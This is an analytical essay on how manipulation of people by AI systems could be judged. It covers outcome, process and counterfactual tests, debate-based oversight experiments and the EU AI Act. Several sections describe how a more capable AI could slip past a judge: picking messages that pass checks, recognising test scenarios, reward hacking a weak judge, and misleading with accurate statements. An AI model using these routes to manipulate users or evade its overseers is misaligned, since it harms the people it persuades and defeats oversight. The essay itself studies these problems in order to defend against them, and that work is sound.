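Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that AI systems will change people and try to set limits on how. Their model separates beliefs from preferences, and they propose five constraints that a policy must satisfy before a developer asks how well it serves the person. One forbids causing too much conflict between her passing wants and her deeper values, and another requires the AI to keep her options open when it is unsure what she wants. The other three are closer to the tests in this comparison.

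The reflective endorsement constraint is an outcome test:

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

Here τ is everything that happened, θ_T is the person's preferences at the end, and D measures how dissatisfied she is with τ when she looks back. D is high if she would have preferred another readily available course. The developer chooses ε, the most dissatisfaction the constraint allows.

Influenced Bob looks back without regret, so the AI that converted him satisfies the constraint. The constraint assumes that the final self is entitled to judge, which a victim of manipulation might dispute if she still could. Kanwal and Tran mention requiring endorsement over a period, not just at one moment. This would help Derek, whose opinion of poetry changes back and forth, but not someone whose change is permanent.

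The bounded influence constraint is a counterfactual test with a tolerance. It limits how far and how fast a person's expected preferences may move from where they would be under a baseline policy. The baseline could be minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. A tight limit would protect Bob but also stop Diana's trainer, because the constraint measures the size of a change regardless of its merit. It also compares averages, so it could miss an AI that was equally likely to push someone in either of two opposite directions.

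Epistemic integrity is the constraint that could distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. It requires that the expected error in each factual belief that shapes a person's preferences does not rise from one step to the next. Converting Bob violates it if the conspiracy theories are false, but Diana can be nudged to exercise without being misled about anything. The developer still needs a standard of evidence to decide what counts as error, and Kanwal and Tran advise caution where reliable evidence is scarce. They apply the constraint only to facts, so it does not help with a dispute about what Ana owes her father.

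Even with the facts settled, this constraint can be too strict or too loose. Maimonides's teacher, who gives beginners an inaccurate notion of a hard theorem, would violate it. The prosecutor's inquiry would satisfy it. We can check this with the Brier score, one of the measures of error that Kanwal and Tran suggest. It is the squared difference between the probability someone gives to a claim and the truth, counted as 1 or 0. Before the inquiry, the trial judge thinks that each defendant has a 30% chance of being guilty, so her expected error is

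0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21

Afterwards she gives 60% of defendants a probability of 0.5 and is rightly certain that the other 40% are innocent, so it is

0.6 × 0.5² + 0.4 × 0² = 0.15

The prosecutor has made her beliefs more accurate while steering her towards the verdicts he wants.

Kanwal and Tran offer the constraints as a sketch and leave the measures, limits and baseline for others to choose. They also admit that a baseline without intervention is a poor guide when someone's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. They conclude that developers must make further moral commitments about which changes count as improvements.

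### Removing the reason to influence

A developer could also try to build an AI that has nothing to gain from changing people's minds. To find out what an AI stands to gain, researchers draw a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. For Ana's adviser, one arrow runs from what it says to what she believes, another from her belief to the sale, and a third from the sale to the commission. Carroll and colleagues (2023) explain that an AI has an "instrumental control incentive" over something if a path from the AI's actions to its reward runs through that thing. The adviser has such an incentive over Ana's belief.

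Incentives are a candidate test for manipulation because some definitions require the influencer to benefit, but an incentive is neither sufficient nor necessary. An AI may never act on an incentive, and Carroll and colleagues add that an untrained system behaving at random could manipulate someone by chance. Incentives are more closely connected to intention. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) formally defines intention and proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path runs from its decision through that outcome to something it values. Cutting the path would therefore rule out intentional influence in this sense, but not accidental influence.

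Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a way to cut it during training. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want for it and easy to do damage by influencing it on purpose. Political beliefs are one of their examples. Their method has three steps:

1. The developer chooses a default action and estimates how the delicate part would develop after it.
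2. For each action the AI might take, the developer calculates the reward it would bring if the delicate part developed in that default way.
3. The AI learns to maximise this adjusted reward, so it gains nothing by changing the delicate part.

They illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path brings a reward of 1. A short path would bring 10, but a person is standing on it beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. If the developer treats the person's position as delicate, the agent takes the long path, because its expected reward is calculated as if the person will stay on the short path whatever the agent does. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path. It responds to changes in the person's position but has no reason to cause them.

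Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated recommender system whose users grow more interested in whatever it shows them. Treating the users' preferences as delicate slowed their drift without a meaningful loss of accuracy. But some drift remained, and even random recommendations caused some. Removing the incentive is enough only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people hear from many sides and can think for themselves. This may not apply to Ana, who heard mostly from one side in the suspicious version of her month.

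Carroll and colleagues class this method with their natural shifts objective, under which the AI pushed Derek into poetry because the self he would have had without the AI wanted it. The AI gained nothing from changing his attitude to poetry, but did so as a side effect. They therefore prefer a broader definition, under which an objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is optimal for it changes how the person's standards develop, whether or not that change is what earns the reward.

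The method is also difficult to use in practice, because the developer needs a correct causal diagram and some way of observing beliefs. Ordinary experiments can't identify the required effects beyond a single step, although simulations can. Deciding what is delicate is a complicated ethical question, as Farquhar and colleagues say. The method doesn't distinguish legitimate changes of mind from illegitimate ones. It relies on the assumption that changes which happen without an incentive will be acceptable.

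An adviser is a hard case because nearly everything useful it does works through its customer's beliefs. If the developer treated Ana's belief about selling as delicate, the adviser could no longer earn its commission by mentioning her father. It would also gain nothing by showing her the accounts, since they too affect the sale only by changing what she believes. The developer could add a separate reward for telling her things that are accurate and relevant, whatever she concludes from them, but would then have to decide whether her father's death is relevant to the sale.

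## What fails when the influencer far outthinks the judge?

Suppose the company keeps its commission but replaces Ana's adviser with one far more intelligent than Ana, her brothers or any court. After a few evenings, the new adviser can predict how she will react to almost anything it says. The tests' definitions still apply to this adviser, but the people applying them know much less than it does. Process, outcome and counterfactual tests each fail at a different point.

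### Tricks that nobody has listed

A process test can protect people well against known tricks. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people ask for advice from an AI model with a harmful hidden objective. Some used an interface that labelled manipulative tactics in the model's replies, explained how the tactics work and pointed out the hidden incentive behind them. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the model's objective than those of the other participants. But the labels covered only 17 known tactics, such as flattery and appeals to authority. A new tactic would get no label, and users who had come to rely on the labels might find their absence reassuring.

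In an opinion piece for the newspaper *De Standaard*, Ginis and Klein propose a shared registry of manipulation techniques, modelled on the databases in which engineers record weaknesses in software. They call the comparison imperfect because engineers can tell when an attacker has made software do something it wasn't intended to do, while human thinking has no specification to check against. Attacks on software also tend to come to light eventually. A person whose belief has shifted usually finds a justification for it and may never notice, so a registry would omit any technique that nobody noticed.

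Even a judge with a complete list of faulty steps could miss an argument that misleads as a whole. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) describes a similar problem in science tests for AI models. On a question meant to test mathematical analysis, a model can find the right number by bisection, which means guessing a range and repeatedly halving it. Every step is correct, but the model has skipped the analysis. When a checker that looks for faulty steps was used to find such shortcuts, only about 42% of the solutions it flagged contained one. AI auditors that looked for the shortcuts directly did better, but they tended to miss them on problems they could not have solved themselves.

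Small doubts can also add up in persuasion. If an argument has 100 independent steps and each is 99% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A judge who examines the steps one at a time would accept every one. AI debate researchers call a related difficulty the obfuscated-arguments problem. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes such arguments as persuasive but hard for the judge to evaluate.

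The disclosure test doesn't solve this. The adviser could truthfully tell Ana that it used its model of her to choose the order of 400 remarks. She would then know, in a sense, how and why it had influenced her, but she couldn't work out what difference the order had made. The adviser would also choose the words of the disclosure and could predict how she would respond to them.

### Several beliefs that would all survive

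In *The limits of corrigibility*, Stuart Armstrong (2018) imagines a valet whose billionaire employer wants to leave his money to a good charity. (An AI is corrigible, roughly, if it helps its user and keeps the user in control.) The billionaire has only a vague idea of what makes a charity good, and asks the valet to teach him. The valet could get him to care about administrative costs, animals, or people like himself. All of these fit his current values, and he might well be happy with any of them afterwards.

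Ana's feelings about the farm may be similarly unsettled. Suppose she could sell her whole share, sell half of it, lease it to the neighbour or leave everything as it is. After a weekend of careful reflection with the full transcript, she would stand by a decision to sell or lease, but not by one to leave everything as it is. An outcome test then stops the adviser from persuading her to change nothing, but not from choosing by commission which of the other three options to promote.

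In principle, an ordinary estate agent has the same freedom, since reflection can lead to many conclusions. But he can't tell in advance which ones Ana would still endorse after the weekend. If he pushes the most profitable one, there is a fair chance that she will reject it when she reads the transcript. An adviser that can predict her reflection can avoid that risk.

Armstrong infers that no list of forbidden methods would be complete if an AI could convince anyone of anything in a gentle, enjoyable hour. We would instead have to compare the beliefs or values the person ended up with to the ones she ideally should have. Working those out means solving most of the problem of what people truly value, and he asks why we wouldn't then have the AI pursue those values directly.

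The corrections that removed planted conspiracy theories are only somewhat reassuring, because the correcting model knew the persuader's instructions and, in the first experiments, was about as capable as the persuader. The person helping Ana reflect would be far less capable than the adviser and wouldn't know its instructions. The adviser could avoid planting any belief that this person was likely to correct.

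### A baseline that only the influencer can compute

A trial gives only an average across people. Estimating what Ana would have believed without the adviser requires a detailed model of how she thinks, and the adviser probably has the best one. If the court asks the adviser for its estimate, it is relying on the suspect for the main evidence. If the court makes its own estimate and the adviser disagrees, the court may be unable to tell whether the adviser is being dishonest or the court itself knows too little.

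An influencer can also change the baseline before anyone measures it. Suppose half of landowners like Ana would favour selling if the adviser had never existed. But the adviser has talked to so many people in the county that non-users have also picked up the view that small farms are finished, and 70% of them now favour selling, compared with 75% of users. A trial comparing users with non-users would show an effect of 5 percentage points, when the adviser's true effect on its users is 25. Ana's neighbour, whose opinion was supposed to be independent, may be repeating what the adviser told his cousin.

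The truth-sensitivity test does not need the baseline, but it works only if copies of the adviser treat the judge's invented farms as real. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. An adviser that recognised an invented farm could advise its owner to keep it, while still advising real owners to sell. The judge needs to invent more convincing farms to fool a more intelligent adviser.

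### Choosing the message that passes

There is a more general argument that doesn't depend on the kind of test. Imagine a very good one, which wrongly clears only 1 in 1,000 of the messages that commit a breach. An influencer writes many such messages and looks for one that would pass. If the test's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of n messages passes is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

| Breaching messages the influencer considers | Chance that at least one would pass |
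|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | more than 99.99% |

A more accurate test only makes the influencer try more messages. If the test wrongly clears 1 message in 10,000, the influencer needs 10,000 candidates for the same 63% chance of getting at least one through, which is not many for an AI system. The test's error rate on ordinary messages is therefore a poor guide to its error rate on messages that an influencer has selected for passing it.

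The calculation assumes that the judge's errors are independent. They aren't if the candidates are all rewordings of one lie and the judge catches either all of them or none. The chance that at least one of 1,000 candidates fools the judge is then 0.1%, the same as for a single candidate. If the 1,000 messages fall into 50 groups, and the judge treats every message in a group alike but errs independently between groups, the chance is about 5%. An influencer therefore gains much more from selecting among different ideas than among rewordings of one idea.

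It also assumes that the influencer can tell which messages would pass before sending any. If it has to find out by trying, and the judge stops it the first time it is caught, its chance of getting a message through is 0.1% again. A copy of the test would solve this problem, and a good imitation would partly solve it. Suppose the imitation picks out 90% of the messages that the judge would clear, but also 1% of those the judge would reject. Out of a million candidates, it picks 900 that would pass and 9,990 that wouldn't, so the judge would still catch about eleven out of twelve. If the imitation wrongly picks only 1 in 10,000 of the messages the judge would reject, 90% of its choices would pass. The capability gap matters here because a more intelligent influencer can predict the judge better.

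Finally, a message that passes is useful to the influencer only if it also changes Ana's mind. If 1 in 100 passing messages would change her mind, the influencer needs about 100,000 candidates for a 63% chance of finding one that does both. If none would, selecting among candidates doesn't help the influencer.

### Selection without a plan

Training can produce a model that fools its judge even if nobody intends it to. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for good answers so that it gives more answers like them. If a judge decides the rewards and mistakenly rewards bad answers, the model learns to give more of those too. Wen and colleagues found that training on people's ratings can produce convincing but factually flawed answers.

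In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on hard mathematics problems, rewarding it whenever a smaller, weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, accepted its answer. The researchers knew the right answers but kept them out of the training. The model improved at first, but later the judge approved more and more of its answers while fewer of them were correct.

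In a second version, the model also played a critic rewarded for convincing the judge that the answer was wrong. The judge then remained reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The gain in peak accuracy is small, but the accuracy also lasted, which matters when there is no answer key to show when to stop training.

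The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs its criticisms grew longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit its criticisms to 150 words, which also kept it from fully explaining complicated errors. They think models trained this way will probably learn to fool the judge unless developers impose a restriction of this kind.

The same thing could happen if the company trained Ana's adviser to convince customers without failing a manipulation test. The adviser would learn the kinds of influence that the test doesn't detect, and it might not recognize that anything was wrong with them.

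### Is there a neutral answer?

A far more intelligent influencer might seem unable to avoid steering people, even when it answers truthfully. Suppose Ana asks how leasing works. The adviser can give either of two equally accurate and equally long explanations, one starting with the steady income and the other with disputes between landlords and tenants. It foresees that she will lease her share if she reads the first and sell it if she reads the second. If it declines to answer, she will take that as a bad sign and sell. It has to do one of these things, and it knows what she will conclude in each case.

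In an earlier part of Armstrong's example, the billionaire is dividing his money among his grandnephews and asks the valet for the family albums. The old man won't have time to look through them all, so the photographs on top could decide who inherits. Armstrong recommends giving him a representative selection or, better still, asking him what he wants to base his choice on. This works for a valet with an ordinary ability to predict people. But a valet who foresaw the effect of every representative selection would still have to pick one, and would be choosing the heirs by doing so.

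One reply is that foreseeing an effect is different from aiming at it. A doctor who has known a patient for twenty years may be certain that he will refuse an operation once he hears the survival rate. She doesn't steer him by telling him if she would have said the same when she expected him to accept. This suggests asking whether the adviser would still give Ana the same explanation about income if it predicted that the explanation would lead her to sell. If it would, its forecast of her decision did not determine its choice of explanation.

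Rohin Shah, an AI researcher who commented on Armstrong's post, based the distinction on the valet's motives. The valet may talk about administrative costs because he has noticed that the billionaire is frugal, but not because charities with low costs are easier for the valet to compare. Ideally, Shah thought, the valet would describe the different ways he could convince the billionaire and ask which ones the billionaire would approve of.

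The reply defeats the claim that every answer from such an adviser is manipulation. Applying it is harder. The adviser needs some other basis for its choice, such as accuracy or brevity, and the two explanations of leasing are equal on both. It could toss a coin. Nobody would then be steering Ana, although whether she kept her land would depend on the toss. (Armstrong says something similar about his own partial remedies, which at best turn manipulation into a random walk.)

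The adviser also can't ignore all its predictions. A good teacher changes a sentence if she foresees that the class will misunderstand it. So the adviser should use its predictions of what Ana will understand but not of what she will decide, though the two are closely connected. Training may also have biased the adviser before it met her. If the company's training favoured explanations that customers called clear, and kept those that led to sales, the adviser could choose the "clearest" one without considering the commission.

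Above all, the judge has to find out why the adviser chose as it did. Paul Christiano, another researcher who replied to Armstrong, would ask it what it is trying to achieve in the conversation. If it admits that it wants him to believe something, he can tell it to stop. If it lies, he can ask related questions, and it will need increasingly elaborate lies to stay consistent. Armstrong answered that it is easy to mislead people with the truth. The valet could say that he was helping his employer to write his will as well as he could, "as specified in my programming". Christiano's questions might expose an adviser that had told a specific lie, but they would work less well on one that had only chosen between two accurate paragraphs.

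### Can weaker judges find the truth?

No experiment has yet tested a human judge against an influencer as far ahead as Ana's new adviser. Researchers have tested how well weaker judges assess stronger AI models, usually through consultancy, where a single model argues for an answer, or debate, where two models argue for different answers or one criticises the other. They use debate in the hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose.

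Early results from debate experiments depended on what information the judge had. Khan and colleagues (2024) gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't read. Debate helped weaker judges find the right answer, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found more mixed results when judges had the same information as the debaters. Some of the benefit in Khan's experiment may therefore have come from debaters quoting the hidden text. A capability gap includes differences in both knowledge and reasoning ability, and quotations help mainly with knowledge.

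Elasky and colleagues tested judges who could see everything, using programming problems and logic puzzles. Adding a critic reduced the share of wrong answers that judges endorsed by 7 to 10 percentage points in three of five pairings of stronger and weaker models, and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped only if it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked what it said. In the two pairings where it didn't help, judges checked much less once the critic had spoken, and treated its objections as evidence in themselves. As the gap between influencer and judge grows, a good enough critic may be easy to supply, but the judge will find the critic's claims harder to check. Elasky and colleagues also report that Engels and colleagues (2025) measured oversight in four games, including debate, and found that it succeeded less often in all four as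 the overseen system grew stronger.

People have done better than some AI judges. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. About half started with a false general belief about their topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. The debaters and consultants were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Judges chose between two statements, so guessing would be right half the time.

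| Judge | Arrangement | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Consultancy | 51% | 49% |
| People | Debate | 41% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 84% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 85% | 90% |
| Gemma 3 4B, a small open model | Debate | 72% | 48% |

The changes for people in consultancy and for Claude Sonnet 4 in debate could be due to chance. People clearly improved with debate, but they were still wrong 42% of the time, and the debaters had only three turns of at most 100 words each. People's confidence was some indication of whether they were right. In a larger pool of participants who read debates, judgments made with at least 85% confidence afterwards were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgments were that confident.

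A single adviser is closer to Ana's situation. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that AI judges assessing claims about Covid and the climate became more accurate when a consultant argued for the truth and much less accurate when it argued for a falsehood. Their accuracy varied less with two debaters.

The consultant may not need rhetorical skill. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 AI judges on answers they had rejected as "definitely incorrect" when no explanation was attached. The judges accepted 36 to 39% of these answers when given a plausible explanation, and 10% when the explanation was empty. Asking for a persuasive explanation was no more effective, on average, than asking for a plain justification. A process test that looked for persuasive tricks might have found nothing wrong with the plain justifications.

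### Can they recognise manipulation?

All of these experiments measure whether the judge finds the truth, which the researchers know in advance. A judge who correctly works out that Ana should sell still doesn't know whether the adviser used her grief to convince her. Researchers also don't know for certain whether manipulation occurred unless they planted it themselves.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had AI models debate who was guilty in four detective stories, with one side accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most versions, they then rewrote one side's speeches in one of four ways: repeating an early claim so that it would stick, using fallacies, adding jargon or making the speeches longer. The rewritten side was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Each of 369 people read a single debate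 and said who they thought was guilty.

The rewriting moved verdicts towards the manipulated side by 8.6 percentage points, but the experiment was too small to show that any of the four methods worked by itself. Only 30% of those who had read a manipulated debate could identify the manipulated side afterwards, and 11% could name the method. Those who identified the side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. Spotting the rhetoric may have protected them, but people who already disbelieved a side may also have been quicker to call it biased.

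Liu and colleagues selected their material much as the arithmetic describes. They tried each manipulated debate on six AI models and rewrote it until at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. Because the messages were selected this way, an ordinary sample of such rhetoric might have affected people less.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. This gap looks larger than the effect of the rhetoric, and one side always has to speak first. But each story used only one speaking order, so the gap may exist because two of the four mysteries were harder.

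These were four familiar kinds of rhetoric, aimed at nobody in particular, in a text readers had just finished. If most people miss manipulation under those conditions, an influencer that tailors new methods to one person should be harder to catch. But the participants had no training in what to look for and gave their verdict before anyone mentioned bias. No comparable experiment has measured how accurately trained judges detect manipulation as the manipulator becomes more capable.

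### How persuasive could any mind be?

The adviser that can talk Ana into anything may never exist. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, says the best evidence for AI persuasion comes from experiments that pay people to talk to a chatbot. In one of the largest, with more than 42,000 people in Britain and 19 models, conversations moved opinions by around 10 points on a 100-point scale. Outside such studies, he argues, it is difficult to get people's attention and even harder to change a view they already hold. AI would make persuasion cheaper but would hardly give campaigns a new kind of power. Simon cites an estimate that it would cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods.

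Other results support him. Eight weeks of hidden argument barely changed people's views on basic income, and the AI's lead over expert debaters disappeared when it had to write as briefly and slowly as they did. In the British study, telling models to use more facts made them more persuasive, while tailoring arguments to the individual had little effect. None of these results suggests that AI has discovered a hidden way to control what people believe.

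There may also be a limit to how persuasive any influencer can be. No intelligence can beat a careful player at noughts and crosses, because the game is simple enough for a person to play perfectly. Persuasion could be similar if people can absorb only so much at a time, distrust strangers who argue too well and go back to their friends' opinions afterwards. It could also be more like chess, where computers far outplay the best humans. Experiments with today's models can't settle which comparison is right, because none of those models is far better than humans at persuasion.

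An AI may get attention more easily when people choose to come back to it. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) presents findings by the UK's AI Security Institute from nearly 100,000 participants, including studies that followed people over time. Some participants came to want more AI companionship while enjoying it less, and people became most attached to an AI that sought a relationship only moderately. Ana also came back by choice, starting the conversation herself on thirty evenings.

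A limit on how persuasive an AI can be would reduce the harm more than it would help the judge. Ana was undecided, so the adviser had to shift her view only slightly to change what she does, and a judge can fail to recognise a small push as easily as a large one. The sceptics' evidence gives good reason to doubt that an AI could persuade any person of any claim, but much less reason to think that a court could tell how it had persuaded Ana.

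### Honest, brilliant and wrong

The company might instead remove the commission and build an adviser that sincerely wants to help. In the discussion below Armstrong's post, Wei Dai describes how this could still go badly. An AI tells its user that, as far as it understands moral philosophy, he should probably value something he doesn't value now, and offers to go through the most important arguments for and against. The AI is completely honest, but it gives some kinds of argument too much weight, and explaining everything as clearly as possible makes its case very convincing. The user asks many questions, gets honest answers, finds nothing wrong and reaches a mistaken conclusion.

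None of the tests would reliably detect a breach here. The user examined reasons and could have rejected them, and the AI hid nothing that it knew. He would endorse the change on reflection, since he would be reflecting with the arguments the AI gave him. The AI might also have argued differently if the evidence available to it had seemed to it to point the other way. Only a test that used an objective standard of good reasons would detect a breach, and a judge would have to understand moral philosophy better than the AI does to apply that standard.

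Christiano replied that people who think alone also get moral questions wrong. He wanted an AI that helps people in the way they want to be helped, even if it didn't remove this risk, and thought it could be cautious about decisions they can't undo. He suggested that changes in work, schooling, family and religion over the last few centuries may have altered people's values without their approval more than AI will. Wei Dai wanted an AI that was at least as good at moral reasoning as at persuasion, even if it sometimes erred, because small errors about how people want their values to develop could grow into large ones.

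A human teacher with a mistaken theory misleads some of his pupils, but they later meet people who disagree with him. Ana's brothers, her neighbour and the court may all consult the same adviser as she does. If the adviser is wrong about what she owes her father, they are likely to be wrong too.

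## Can the tests be combined, or replaced by limits on the influencer?

Each test misses some manipulation that another might catch, so a judge could apply a process test, an outcome test and a counterfactual test to the same change of belief. The judge would then need a rule for when the tests give different results.

Suppose that each of the three tests misses 20% of breaches and wrongly flags 10% of legitimate changes, and that their errors are independent. If the judge finds a breach whenever any test flags one, the judge misses a breach only when all three tests miss it, or 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. But at least one test will wrongly flag 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% of legitimate changes. If the judge instead requires all three tests to flag a breach, only 0.1³ = 0.1% of legitimate changes are wrongly found to be breaches, but the judge misses 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8% of actual breaches.

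The last two columns of this table show what would happen to 1,000 changes of belief, of which 50 were breaches:

| The judge finds a breach when | Breaches missed | Legitimate changes wrongly flagged | Breaches caught | Wrong findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single test flags it, with no others in use | 20% | 10% | 40 | 95 |
| Any of the three flags it | 0.8% | 27.1% | 50 | 257 |
| At least two flag it | 10.4% | 2.8% | 45 | 27 |
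| All three flag it | 48.8% | 0.1% | 26 | 1 |

Requiring flags from two tests catches more breaches than relying on a single test, and fewer of the findings are wrong. Acting on a flag from any test catches nearly every breach, but about five in six of the findings are wrong.

The tests probably don't err independently, because they share evidence. If the adviser has convinced Ana that her brothers are liars, she may tell the judge that nobody misled her, that she stands by her decision, and that she would never have listened to them anyway. That one belief would distort the evidence for all three tests. Suppose each test misses 20% of breaches. If their errors were independent, a judge who acts when any test flags a breach would miss 0.8% of them. If 10% of breaches escape all three tests for a reason like Ana's, and the tests err independently on the rest, the judge would miss about 10%.

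An influencer that adapts to the tests makes this worse. Even if the tests' errors on ordinary messages are independent, so that one breaching message in 125 passes all three, an influencer that can predict the verdicts needs about 575 candidates for a 99% chance of finding such a message. If it sends only messages that pass all three tests, the judge learns nothing more from the second and third tests than from the first. Combining the tests still forces the influencer to search through more candidates, since it would need only about 21 to beat one test. The messages that pass all three may also be less persuasive.

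### A combination in European law

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans the sale and use of AI systems that manipulate people in a harmful way. The ban has several elements, all of which must be present:

| Element | Wording | Nearest test |
|---|---|---|
| A forbidden technique | "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" | Process test |
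| An impaired ability to decide | "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision" | Process test |
| A changed decision | "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken" | Counterfactual test |
| Harm to the person or to others | "significant harm", which has happened or is reasonably likely | None of the three |

The harm requirement differs from an outcome test because it concerns how people fare, not what they would endorse. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* give the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The ban doesn't cover this chatbot, because it is unlikely to do significant harm. The chatbot would still fail most process tests if the smokers had not agreed to the technique.

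The guidelines make the other elements easier to prove. An AI system can break the ban even if nobody intended it to manipulate people, for instance if it learned manipulative techniques in training. Authorities also don't have to prove that a particular person's decision changed. They can ask whether the technique was likely to impair the decisions of an average member of the affected group, or of one individual if the system tailored its manipulation to that person.

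In one passage of its guidelines, the Commission describes manipulation as leading people to decisions they might not have made "if they were fully aware of the influences at play". This turns the counterfactual test into a disclosure test, because it compares a person's decision with the one they would have made under the same influence if they had known how it worked. The guidelines are not binding. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the ban authoritatively.

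Since every element must be present, we should expect few wrong findings and many missed breaches, as with the rule that requires a positive result on all three tests. The Commission wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly because companies that break it face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) objected in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* that a draft of the Act protected people's behaviour but not their preferences. The ban could therefore miss an AI system that changes what someone wants now but affects what she does only much later. The final text still refers to behaviour, but the guidelines partly answer the objection. They mention the formation of opinions and beliefs, and allow authorities to act before harm occurs.

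Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, accepts that the Act covers harm that builds up over time, but doubts it will prevent harm from long, manipulative conversations with a chatbot. He discusses a Belgian man who killed himself after talking to a chatbot for six weeks. The man was already in despair, so it would be difficult to prove that the conversations caused his death.

Ana's adviser could escape the ban too. Its remarks about her father might count as a technique that exploits a psychological weakness, and her decision might well have been different without them. But if the buyer pays a fair price, she may not suffer the significant harm that the ban requires. A separate ban on exploiting vulnerable people probably doesn't help her, since it covers only vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. EU consumer law may protect her better.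 It forbids misleading commercial practices without requiring significant harm, so the hidden commission could be enough to break it.

### Accuracy, speed and length

Rules could instead limit how the influencer behaves, so that nobody has to judge the resulting belief. Speed limits work this way, since the police don't have to show that a fast driver was careless. Limits on influencers will sometimes restrict harmless persuasion and permit manipulation, but a judge may be able to enforce them without understanding everything the influencer does.

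A rule requiring accuracy would help when a belief rests on invented evidence but seems well supported to the person who holds it. Such a rule could work well, since Costello and colleagues found that telling GPT-4o to be accurate greatly weakened its case for conspiracy theories but not its case against them. The rule would barely restrict honest persuaders where the facts are settled, but someone has to decide what counts as accurate where they are not.

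An adviser can also say only accurate things and keep quiet about the railway station. The European Commission cites a Court of Justice ruling that even accurate information can mislead if a company presents it in a way that distorts the consumer's decision. A stronger rule would require the adviser to volunteer the best evidence against its recommendation, but a judge enforcing that rule would have to know what the best evidence was.

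Another weakness of process tests is that neither the target nor the judge can check dozens of claims in a few minutes. Limiting an AI to human speed and message length addresses this, and enforcing the limits requires only a clock and a word count. In the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, such limits made the AI 4.2 points less persuasive, which removed its lead over the coached debaters. These conversations had about as many turns as those without limits, so the AI didn't become less persuasive because people left early.

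The limited AI was still as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters, and the researchers measured only the effect of single conversations. At about 12 factual claims per conversation, an adviser under the same limits could make 360 claims to Ana in thirty evenings, so the rule would need a monthly cap as well. The rule would also slow down good explanations along with bad ones, so anyone who wanted the farm's accounts explained in detail would have to wait a minute and a half for every fifty words.

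Neither rule prevents an adviser from steering Ana through its choice of words. A developer could have a weaker AI model rephrase each reply before she sees it, which would disrupt any effect that depended on exact wording. The weaker model could also rephrase her messages before the adviser reads them, to remove clues about her mood. The replies would lose some clarity and warmth, and the adviser could still choose which points to make. Today's models are not persuasive enough for anyone to test how well rephrasing would work against a far more capable model.

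### Disclosing aims and methods

Disclosure is meant to expose hidden purposes, which a judge often can't find in a transcript. Since August 2026, the AI Act has required companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI system. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested whether this disclosure is enough. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Its instructions were to persuade with facts and evidence and to conceal that it was trying to persuade.

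One group saw no disclosure. A second saw a prominent label identifying the chatbot as AI. A third saw the same label and the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal.

| Disclosure | Average movement towards the policy (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label, aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98% of participants in every group said so afterwards, and almost 30% of those who had seen no label remembered seeing one. Krook worries that labels can deepen people's trust in a chatbot. In this experiment, the label had little or no effect on how warmly people felt towards the chatbot or how manipulative they found it, though a single short conversation can't show what happens over months.

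Disclosing the aim and instructions made people argue back more, rate the conversation as more manipulative, think worse of the campaign and support harsher penalties for it. It also halved the chatbot's effect, even though the chatbot was arguing from evidence, so disclosure could be a serious drawback for a health authority with a good case.

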